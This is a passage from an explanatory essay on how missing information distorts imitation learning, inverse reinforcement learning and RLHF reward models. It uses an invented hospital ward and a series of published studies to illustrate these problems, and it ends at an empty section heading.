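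In Tagor and colleagues' tests, ordinary imitation methods almost never succeeded. Cloning with only the right inputs achieved 89 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but 71 percent in a large one, because small errors accumulated until the robot was somewhere the expert had never been. Their new algorithms also use the right inputs, but they practise in the maze, and they averaged about 90 percent of the expert's success rate across all the tasks. To keep the calculation manageable over a thousand or more steps, they search for the right inputs within a short window of time instead of the whole history. But the researchers knew the correct diagram because they designed the hidden influences themselves. In a hospital, the correct diagram is unknown, and a machine can't practise on patients as freely as it can in a simulation.

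### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A learner that makes many decisions in the same situation may be able to work out the hidden input as it goes along. But to do this it has to interpret its own past actions correctly, which an ordinary clone doesn't do.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem using an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that the box contains the prize, although the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

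Let $u$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ what the learner observes afterwards. When an expert who knows $u$ chose the action, the action is evidence about $u$, and the right calculation is

$$P(u \mid a, o) \propto P(u)\,P(a \mid u)\,P(o \mid u, a)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". When the learner chose the action without knowing $u$, it should leave out the middle term:

$$P(u \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(u)\,P(o \mid u, a)$$

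The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the learner imposed. The learner can learn from the action's effects, but not from the fact that it took the action.

Suppose the ward's clone reviews each patient every hour and can read its own earlier decisions in the file. It decides at random not to call a doctor for the talkative man who has gone quiet. An hour later, the file shows that nobody called, which in the training data meant that the patient was his usual self. So the clone doesn't call this time either, and each new entry looks like more evidence that he is fine.

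Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied this kind of repetition, which they call *latching*, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In one experiment, the learner faces five levers, one of which is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the learner gets a signal about whether the lever was correct, but the signal is sometimes wrong.

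Suppose the expert picks the correct lever 90 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time, and the signal is wrong 30 percent of the time. The learner pulls a wrong lever and gets a negative signal. The signal should multiply the odds that this lever is the correct one, rather than any given other lever, by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But a clone that treats the pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.025, or 36. Together, the two factors raise the odds about 15-fold, so the clone pulls the wrong lever again.

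In some of Swamy and colleagues' tests, clones kept pulling the same lever for 2,000 steps and were right only a fifth of the time, no better than chance. A slight change in the reliability of the expert or the signal could make a clone succeed or fail. Clones did better over a wider range of signals when the expert made more mistakes, because they then treated each of their own pulls as weaker evidence. Learners that correctly gave their own pulls no weight as evidence matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

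Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can eventually match an expert who knows something it doesn't if three conditions hold. The hidden fact must stay fixed for long enough, or leave enough of a trace, for the learner's observations to reveal it. The learner must be able to recover from mistakes it makes before it works out the fact. During training, it must also either act and see what happens, or ask the expert what to do in situations its own actions have led to.

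Let $\varepsilon$ be the error that remains in the learner's copying after a long time, and $H$ the most the expert can lose in recovering from one mistake. The learner's average shortfall per step is then at most $\varepsilon H$ in the long run. Ordinary cloning has no such guarantee. Its bound adds up all the errors, including early ones, and for some problems the shortfall is about as large as this bound.

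Giving a clone more history can make it worse. In another experiment, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed that only the expert knew. The learner could see whether it was going too fast or too slow, so its recent history contained clues to the target speed. Yet clones that saw the last five steps did worse than clones that saw only the current step. History did little harm to a learner that could consult the expert during training.

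The condition about recovery is the hardest to meet on a ward. A machine could order an extra check on a patient and learn from the result, much as a nurse would. But if the first sign that a patient is unwell is his deterioration, the machine learns too late to help him. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee averages losses over a very long run, so early losses like this do not affect it.

### When the hidden input becomes more common

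A clone's average decision also depends on how common the hidden input was in its training data. Suppose a winter virus raises the share of patients who aren't their usual selves from 25 to 40 percent. When the nurse decides, she calls a doctor more often, and 5.2 percent of all patients deteriorate. When the clone decides, it still calls for only 25 percent of patients, and 14.2 percent of all patients deteriorate.

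Showing the learner the missing input from now on may not fix this. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the old data lack an input that the learner can see once deployed. They found that an unknown change in the input's frequency can make the old data useless or even harmful.

For example, the ward might add a reliable box for "not their usual self", which the learner has to combine with an old log showing that the nurse called a doctor for 25 percent of patients. If 25 percent of the old patients weren't their usual selves, a nurse with a fixed rule must have called for exactly those patients. But if 75 percent weren't, the nurse could have called only for patients who *were* their usual selves. A learner that guessed the wrong percentage could learn the opposite of the nurse's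 rule. Any person would dismiss the second possibility, but only because we already know what nurses are trying to achieve.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this kind of catastrophe can happen when the hidden input changes which actions are good but does not affect what happens next in the recorded situation. If the input does affect what happens next, the data contain clues about it. If the input does not affect which results are good, the learner can safely adopt any fixed rule that reproduces the expert's overall pattern of situations and actions, provided every value of the input that occurs in use also occurred in the data. They also show that a learner that receives the true reward while practising can use the old data and still reach the best policy, because the reward reveals when the data are misleading.

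### Separating the expert's knowledge from shared ignorance

An expert may not know everything that the record lacks. In the airline example from Shao and colleagues, the staff know the season but not the fluctuating costs, and the data include neither. Past prices reflect both, so a learner that uses those prices to infer the season may also copy the effect of the costs.

Shao and colleagues assume that the recorded action is the expert's choice plus noise:

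$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^\varepsilon$$

Here $s_t$ is the recorded situation at time $t$, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u_t^o$ is what only the expert sees, and $u_t^\varepsilon$ is the noise that nobody sees. An ordinary clone with access to the history learns to predict both the expert's choice and the noise, because costs that were high last week are probably still high today.

Their solution assumes that the noise fades after some number of steps, $k$. Prices from before then can't contain any information about today's costs, but they may still contain information about the season. The method, called DML-IL, first trains a model to predict the last $k$ steps from the older history. It then trains the copy on these predicted steps instead of the real ones, so the copy can't pick up the current noise. Economists call the older history an *instrument*, a variable that is related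 to the learner's inputs but not to the noise. If $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$ and $\pi_h$ is the copy, the method looks for a copy that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

so that its errors average out to zero whatever the older history was.

Shao and colleagues tested this on a simulated ticket market and three simulated walking or running robots, using 40 expert demonstrations of 500 steps each. The robots' experts knew a changing target speed that the data left out, and wind-like noise disturbed the robots' movements. DML-IL came closest to the expert in every case. A method that removed the noise but did not infer the expert's knowledge did moderately well. Ordinary clones did little better than random behaviour in the ticket market, even with access to the history, so the history was not useful without a way to handle the noise.

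DML-IL lost its advantage as the noise lasted longer. In the ticket market, the hidden season changed about every 30 steps. When the noise took 20 steps to fade, the method had to rely on prices so old that they contained little information about the current season, and it did about as well as the method that ignored the expert's knowledge. On the invented ward, the method would fail completely if a cue left no trace in the earlier record.

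The method also assumes that the noise adds to the action in a simple way, and someone must supply $k$ or an upper limit for it, which the data generally can't confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that these assumptions often fail in healthcare, where hidden factors tend to interact with treatment in more complicated ways.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) does not use an instrumental variable. It treats imperfect measurements as *proxies*, meaning recorded signs of a true state that is not itself recorded, and uses them to recover the expert's policy from a fixed log. This could suit a hospital that has several rough measurements of the condition a doctor was responding to. It can't help with a nurse's impression that was never measured, even roughly.

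## Inferring values when the reasons for actions are missing

A model trained to copy the nurse's decisions without the cue she uses calls a doctor for the wrong patients. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm trained on the same log can do more damage, because it estimates what she values and then acts on that estimate in settings where her work was never observed.

### What the person knew

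Someone leaves home for a café, not knowing that it has already closed. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm that assumes people know everything relevant can't infer that this person wanted a drink, since the café had none to sell. Steinhardt and Evans point out that it would instead infer a preference for something else, such as going for a walk.

Several explanations often fit the same action. A person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want one of its side effects. Each explanation implies different preferences, but a log of pills taken would be the same in every case. Similarly, an algorithm observing someone who keeps forgetting their passwords might infer that they like resetting them.

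The person in the café example knows less than the algorithm assumes, whereas the nurse on the invented ward knows more. Steinhardt and Evans note that when someone knows more than the algorithm assumes, their best plan can look irrational to an observer who can't see the reasons for it.

Misjudging what a person was able to do has a similar effect. If an algorithm treats an action as possible when it wasn't, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. A night nurse who didn't call a doctor because none was on duty would seem not to care whether her patients got worse.

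A wrong account of someone's values can also predict their behaviour very well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that says this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time. A model that has the goal right, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, could easily predict less accurately. An algorithm that picks whichever model predicts best would then pick the wrong values.

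Another experiment applied inverse reinforcement learning to a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it until the last day. After six days, a standard model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

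A company like Facebook can store what was on a user's screen as well as what the user clicked, which seems to avoid some of these problems. But Steinhardt and Evans describe such data as "incomplete in a very systematic way", since it covers only what people do online. A log would capture a student reading course notes and Wikipedia most days, but it is much less likely to include the final exam, or the internship the student got by doing well in it. If these gaps were random, data from more students would gradually fill them in. But the exam is missing from nearly every student's log, so even a million logs would contain a lot of reading and very little evidence of why the students did it.

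### What the ward's log implies about the nurse

Let $H$ be how much the nurse values preventing one deterioration, and $c$ the burden of one escalation, including the doctor's time. Suppose $H = 100c$. Escalating a patient who isn't their usual self cuts the risk of deterioration by 30 percentage points. She values that reduction at $0.30 \times 100c = 30c$, which is more than $c$, so she escalates. Escalating anyone else imposes the same burden and has no benefit.

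An algorithm without her cue can't tell the patients apart. Assume, generously, that it knows the true average effect of escalation, perhaps from a randomised trial. (The raw log would make escalation look harmful.) That average is $0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.075$, or 7.5 points. The nurse doesn't escalate 75 percent of these patients, so the algorithm infers that not escalating is usually the better choice:

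$$0.075H - c < 0, \quad\text{so}\quad H < 13.3c$$

An algorithm that had the cue would have inferred only that $0.30H > c$, which means $H$ is at least $3.3c$ and has no upper limit. The algorithm without the cue infers an upper limit of $13.3c$ only because the cue is missing.

The softer model of choice, in which better actions are merely more likely, doesn't help. It treats the nurse's 25 percent as a noisy preference for not calling, and solving for $H$ gives

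$$H = \frac{c - 1.10\,\sigma}{0.075}$$

where $\sigma$ is the assumed noise. If $\sigma$ is half of $c$, the estimate is about $6c$. If $\sigma$ equals $c$, the estimate is negative, which would mean that the nurse wants her patients to deteriorate. Both versions predict her 25 percent calling rate exactly, so checking their predictions against another year of her shifts wouldn't expose the mistake.

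The mistake matters more when the algorithm's estimate is used elsewhere. Suppose that on a new ward, escalation cuts every patient's risk by 5 percentage points. By the nurse's values, the benefit of each escalation is $5c$, which outweighs the $c$ she counts against it, so she would escalate everyone. By the learned values, the benefit is at most $0.67c$, so the machine would escalate no one, and 50 more patients in every 1,000 would deteriorate than under the nurse. A clone that still escalated a quarter of patients at random would prevent about 12 of those 50 deteriorations. The learned reward function therefore does worse on the new ward than a copy of the nurse's behaviour, although reward functions are supposed to carry over better to new situations.

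The algorithm can also overestimate $H$. If 60 percent of patients weren't their usual selves, the nurse would escalate most patients, and the algorithm would infer that $H$ is above $5.6c$. A nurse who held that $H = 4c$ would have made exactly the same calls, so the estimate would be too high for her.

The café mistake can also happen on the ward. Suppose a blood result shows that escalation would cut the patient's risk by 40 percentage points, but the nurse never opens it and so doesn't call. An algorithm that assumes she read it will infer that $H$ is below $2.5c$.

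IRL has the same trouble when drivers react to the car in front slowing down but the learner can't see that it is slowing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* shows that standard IRL may produce a worse policy than the driver's, even if the learner correctly assumes that the driver wants more distance between the cars.

Sometimes no reward function based on the record could be right, because the reward depends on something that only the expert sees. The model in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) allows for this. For example, a patient may have told his nurse that he never wants to go back to intensive care. Transferring him would be wrong, even though it would be right for another patient with an identical file. The algorithm then lacks part of what made the action good, as well as part of what the nurse knew about its effects.

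### Preferences and irrationality

Even an algorithm that could see everything the nurse sees and predict her every action couldn't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The algorithm observes only the resulting policy $\pi$, and has to find a pair for which

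$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function $R$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$, because we can choose a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann call the one-line proof trivial.

When several explanations fit a person's behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and finds that this preference doesn't help identify the person's values. Any complete explanation can be used to compute the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that description, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that their only goal is to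 do exactly what they do.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer but don't prove it. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. A person who pursues $R$ competently behaves just like a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and always chooses what is worst for their own aims.

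Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm already predicts the person perfectly, so more observation can't settle what the person wants. Settling that requires what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

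On the ward, such assumptions eliminate the absurd explanations quickly. All of the nurses below would call a doctor for a quarter of patients with identical records:

| What the nurse wants | How she chooses | What she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Patients to stay well ($H = 100c$) | Takes the best option | Who isn't their usual self |
| Patients to stay well, but much less strongly ($H = 6c$) | Makes many mistakes | Only the record |
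| Nothing | Follows a habit | Who isn't their usual self |
| Patients to deteriorate | Always takes the worst option for her aims | Who isn't their usual self |

If we assume that nurses have ordinary human motives and some competence, we can dismiss the last two nurses but not the first two. One of these two is well informed and the other is careless, and their values for $H$ differ by a factor of about 17.

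Missing inputs therefore make the problem worse in a way that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't cover, because they assume that the algorithm sees the same situation as the person. If it doesn't, it has to guess three things at once:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_u \underbrace{P(u \mid x)}_{\text{what she saw}}\; \underbrace{p}_{\text{how she chose}}(\underbrace{R}_{\text{what she wanted}})(a \mid x, u)$$

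Even if we assume the nurse is perfectly rational, any $H$ above $c$ fits her decisions unless we limit what she could have seen. For any such $H$, escalation might have cut the risk by more than $c/H$ for the patients she chose and by less for the others. To narrow down $H$, the algorithm needs evidence about what she saw or about how escalation affected the patients she chose.

### Small errors in the model of behaviour

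Every inverse reinforcement learning algorithm used in practice assumes something about how people choose, and the assumption is always somewhat wrong. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have studied how much this error matters.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a wrong value for the noise $\sigma$ does little harm in the softer model, because it only rescales the whole reward function. A wrong $\sigma$ changed the estimate of $H$ on the ward because we held $c$ fixed. The model can also recover a reward function with the correct best actions from many other kinds of imperfect behaviour, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

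The ward's log violates that last condition even though the nurse never makes a mistake. Escalating an average patient brings her a benefit of $7.5c$ and a loss of $c$, so escalation looks like the best action from the record alone, yet she escalates only a quarter of the time. Because the log leaves out information she uses, she appears to pick the worse option most of the time.

Other errors can be disastrous, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if an algorithm is at all wrong about how actions affect what happens next, or about how heavily the person discounts the future, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is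 possible.

A fair bet shows why. Suppose an algorithm believes that escalated patients have a 10 percent risk of deteriorating. A bet that pays 1 if an escalated patient stays well and costs 9 if she deteriorates is then worth nothing on average:

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$$

Adding this bet to the nurse's reward function wouldn't change the algorithm's predictions of what she will do, so her behaviour can't rule the bet out, even with the stakes multiplied by a million. But if the true risk is 11 percent, the bet loses 0.1 on average, and at the multiplied stakes that loss would outweigh everything else she cares about.

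Nobody values patients' health in this way, so the algorithm could be restricted to sensible reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that such restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward function is still allowed. On the ward, the algorithm considered only $H$ and $c$, which excludes strange bets, but it still inferred that $H$ was below $13.3c$ when it was $100c$. It made this error because it modelled escalation as cutting everyone's risk by 7.5 points, whereas the nurse knew that the cut was 30 points for some patients and nothing for the rest.

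They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to a completely wrong reward function. Under the softer model, a nurse who very slightly favours calling a doctor might call 50.1 percent of the time, and one who very slightly prefers not to might call 49.9 percent of the time. No ordinary log is long enough for anyone to tell them apart reliably. It makes little difference which nurse is on duty, but a machine that optimises one nurse's values will call a doctor either for everyone or for no one, depending on whose values it adopts.

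These worst-case results show what an algorithm can't guarantee, but they don't measure how often it fails. Skalse and Abate's longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better psychological models could therefore help with biases like Alice's procrastination. They would help much less on the ward, where an algorithm with a perfect theory of how nurses decide might still not know that a talkative man had gone quiet.

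### How much would have to be missing

If we trust an expert, we can work out how much information the record must lack for the expert's decisions to make sense. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this.

Benac and colleagues start from an example much like the ward, in which doctors treat a quarter of patients differently because of low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may conclude that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. They say that accepting this conclusion depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors, and they choose to trust the doctors.

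Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, works as follows:

1. Run ordinary IRL on the record to get one reward function shared by all patients, then freeze it.
2. Give each hospital stay $n$ its own adjustment $z_n$. This adds or subtracts reward for particular treatments when the patient's measurements are close to certain typical values.
3. Find the smallest adjustments that make the logged treatments look close to optimal.

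In symbols, the method looks for

$$\min \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} \lVert a_{nt} - \pi^*(z_n, x_{nt}) \rVert \le \zeta$$

where $a_{nt}$ is the treatment at hour $t$ of stay $n$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy given the adjusted reward, and $\zeta$ is how much mismatch to tolerate. The size $\lVert z_n \rVert$ is the sum of the adjustments, ignoring their signs. Freezing the shared reward function first means that the adjustments have to explain only what the record can't. They don't reveal what the missing facts were.

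In simulations with known answers, the sizes were about right. When one hidden fact determined whether a traveller turned left or right, the average size was 1.2. It was 1.1 when the same fact controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts controlled one turn each. The method therefore measured how much was hidden, not just how many decisions were hard to predict.

Benac and colleagues then applied it to 1,684 intensive care stays in Boston by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors gave fluids, a vasopressor, both or neither. The full version of the data included 14 clinical measurements and the time since the stay began.

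| What the algorithm could see | Treatments matched by ordinary IRL | Treatments matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and all 14 measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Adding measurements with little information about treatment barely changed the size, while adding informative ones cut it by more than half. A good measure of missing information should behave this way. The remaining 5.6 is harder to interpret.

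### When noise counts as missing information

The algorithm works out each stay's adjustment from the treatments given during that stay, then uses it to explain those same treatments, so the 89 percent is not a prediction rate. With enough freedom, adjustments could match any sequence of treatments, even a random one. Benac and colleagues compare their figures with 50 to 60 percent for earlier methods on this task, but nothing in the comparison suggests that those methods had a separate adjustment for every patient.

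The method also assumes that the doctors were close to optimal, so it counts whatever they did inconsistently as information that the record lacks. The ward shows what this means for a nurse who is merely erratic. Suppose that each logged decision has to look at least 90 percent likely. Ordinary IRL gives every patient a 25 percent chance of escalation. In units of $\sigma$, the average adjustment needed is then

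$$0.25\,(\ln 9 + \ln 3) + 0.75\,(\ln 9 - \ln 3) \approx 1.65$$

The answer is 1.65 whether the nurse recognises exactly which patients have changed or picks one patient in four at random. Benac and colleagues report no tests of an expert who has no extra information and chooses erratically, so their results don't show how the method would score such an expert.

Longer stays give some protection against this. The method counts each adjustment once per stay, so it penalizes a single lasting cause that explains many hours of treatment less than a series of unrelated whims. But doctors' habits can last too. If one doctor prefers to start vasopressors early and another prefers to wait, their patients will seem to have different hidden needs.

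Some of the apparently missing information is probably in the hospital's files. The 14 measurements describe the patient in the current hour and leave out earlier readings and the previous hour's treatment. A patient on a vasopressor now will often still be on it an hour later. An algorithm that isn't given the earlier treatment has to account for each such stay with an adjustment, even if the doctor's reasons were ordinary.

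The result is best read as conditional, like the sensitivity analyses economists use to estimate how strong an omitted factor would have to be to overturn a finding. If these doctors were nearly optimal and the model is otherwise right, then at least this much is missing from the records. That could help a hospital decide where to improve its records, since the adjustments show where doctors' choices are hardest to explain. But the result can't justify the assumption that the doctors were nearly optimal. Meehl's warning about broken legs applies here too, and only evidence from outcomes, as in ExpertTest, can show whether the doctors' unexplained choices helped patients.

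### Sen's objection

Economists argued over a similar problem long before IRL. In 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice. In the *revealed preference* theory that grew out of this, a person who picks $x$ when $y$ is available prefers $x$ to $y$. Economists need only check that the person's choices are consistent, without asking what the person thinks or feels.

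The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people's choices don't always reflect their preferences. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who follow a code of loyalty will stay silent. An observer would infer that they don't mind a longer sentence, although each minds very much. According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen also argued that the word "reveal" presupposes some inner state for behaviour to reveal. Behaviour may not reveal that state, since people sometimes act to conceal what they want.

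*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses another of Sen's examples, in which a polite guest takes an apple if there are two in the fruit bowl, but takes nothing if there is only one, so as not to have the last. By the theory's test, this guest is inconsistent, preferring an apple to nothing on one occasion and nothing to an apple on the other. If a machine's log records only "took an apple" and "took nothing", without the number of apples in the bowl, the guest looks roughly indifferent to apples.

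One reply is that the theory was never meant to describe the mind, and that a preference is just a compact summary of choices, useful for predicting what people will buy when prices change. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, accepts that modern versions of the theory partly escape Sen's criticism, but argues that it still applies outside consumer choice and markets. The reply is of little use to someone who wants a machine to serve people's values. For example, "escalates one patient in four" is a good summary of the nurse's choices on the old ward but gives no guidance about the new one.

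Critics have also made the point about the café, that a choice shows what someone wants only if we know what they believed. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that such arguments establish much less. Economists need to refer to people's minds only to describe the options, and can still treat preference as a pattern in behaviour. The guest, for example, is choosing between nothing and *the last* apple, which is a different option from an apple with another left in the bowl. Describing the options this way removes the inconsistency.

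This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it depends on knowing how the person choosing saw the options. The nurse was deciding whether to call about a man who had stopped talking. The log describes the decision as whether to call about a patient with borderline vital signs, and nothing in it shows that this description is incomplete. Sen thought that economists overestimated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them, and underestimated how hard it is to learn about them from what they do.

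## Ratings and clicks as records of preference

Companies that train language models do ask people what they want, but usually in a very compressed way. They show someone a question and two answers, and ask which answer is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If $r(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, the usual assumption is that

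$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

This is the softer model of choice from IRL, applied to two options. The language model then practises writing answers that get high scores.

The record of a comparison contains the question, the two answers and the choice. It usually leaves out the rater's reasons, what they needed the answer for, and what they knew about the subject. *Hidden context* means facts that shaped a person's rating or choice but are not stored with it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. The company doesn't store incomes with the ratings, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant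 out, and the few users who need it to afford college never learn about it.

As on the invented ward, the learner gets only an average over people who look identical in the record.

### Ratings as votes

The averaging follows a particular rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often, the learned scores rank answers by their *Borda count*. This is an old voting rule. With $n$ answers, it is the share of comparisons that an answer wins, averaged over its rivals:

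$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ chosen over } b)$$

This can go wrong, as in an example from the proof with three answers and three groups of users, where each user picks whichever answer benefits them more.

| | Share of users | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to group 1 | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to group 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to group 3 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
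| Average benefit | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Answer A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 percent against A and 90 percent against C, for an average of 65 percent. The learned score therefore ranks B first, although A has more than twice the average benefit and a majority prefers it to either alternative. B leads only because it beats C so often, and A would have come first if C had not been an option.

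Raters, like voters, can also gain by lying. If everyone in group 1 claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.35 and A would win.

A better way of fitting the scores wouldn't solve the general problem, because these choices show which answer a user prefers but not by how much. Suppose half of users gain 3 from an answer and the other half lose 1, so the average effect is a gain of 1. If instead half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is a loss of 1. In both cases, half of users would choose the answer, so the data would be identical.

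If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to the value of every answer, the learned order still matches the order by average benefit. The two orders can differ when an answer matters far more to some people than to others, as with the grant. Average benefit is also a debatable target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

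In practice people make mistakes, and the mistakes carry some information. Someone who barely prefers A will choose B fairly often, whereas someone who needs A hardly ever will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit a method could still lose when choices work this way. They put each user's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1, and use $\beta$ for how reliably users pick the better answer. If each user makes one comparison, the share of the best possible average benefit that a method can guarantee is at most

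$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1 - e^{-\beta}}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is 5, a user choosing between the best and worst conceivable answers picks the best one 99.3 percent of the time, yet the guarantee is only about 39 percent. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, essentially reaches this limit. RLHF can do far worse, particularly because developers keep the trained model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues' bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit users of a typical chatbot lose.

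### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to find out whether hidden context is affecting a set of ratings. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every answer and predicts choices by

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

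where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. An answer that divides people will sometimes beat very good answers and sometimes lose to poor ones, and the model fits such results best by giving it a wide spread. The share of all the variation that comes from differences between the means is

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

so a low $r^2$ is a sign of hidden context.

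The researchers tested this on comparisons published by Anthropic. In one part of the data, raters had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other they had picked the less harmful one. The $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without labeling which was which.

This was a fairly easy test. In the original data, the aim could be inferred from the questions, because most of those in the harm data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite aim, to strengthen the conflict they were trying to detect. An $r^2$ value is also hard to interpret on its own. A second version of the method gave 0.53 for the harm data alone, the same value that indicated mixed aims in the first version. A developer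 would need similar data with a single aim for comparison.

The spread can still be useful. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Ordinary scores learned from the mixed data were higher for the harmful answer on 25 percent of jailbreak prompts. When the researchers instead judged each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its range, that share fell to 13 percent in the better version, while accuracy in judging helpfulness dropped only from 68 to 66 percent.

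Distributional preference learning can't identify what causes the spread in an answer's results. Two groups with opposite needs can produce it, but so can careless raters, and Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as a kind of hidden context. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who rated what, no method in a broad class of standard estimators can reliably recover how much raters' preferences vary, even from unlimited data. Distributional preference learning produces a figure only because it assumes the variation has a particular shape.

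Patients' outcomes can help separate a clinician's private knowledge from noise, but most ratings have no such check. If a student prefers an answer about scholarships to one about essay writing, nothing later will show that the preference was correct. Asking the student again would show whether the preference is consistent, but people can be consistent because of a lasting misunderstanding, or change their minds for good reasons. Some ratings have a checkable part, such as whether a medical claim is true or a program runs, and a rater can be wrong about that part.

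### People who write their own questions

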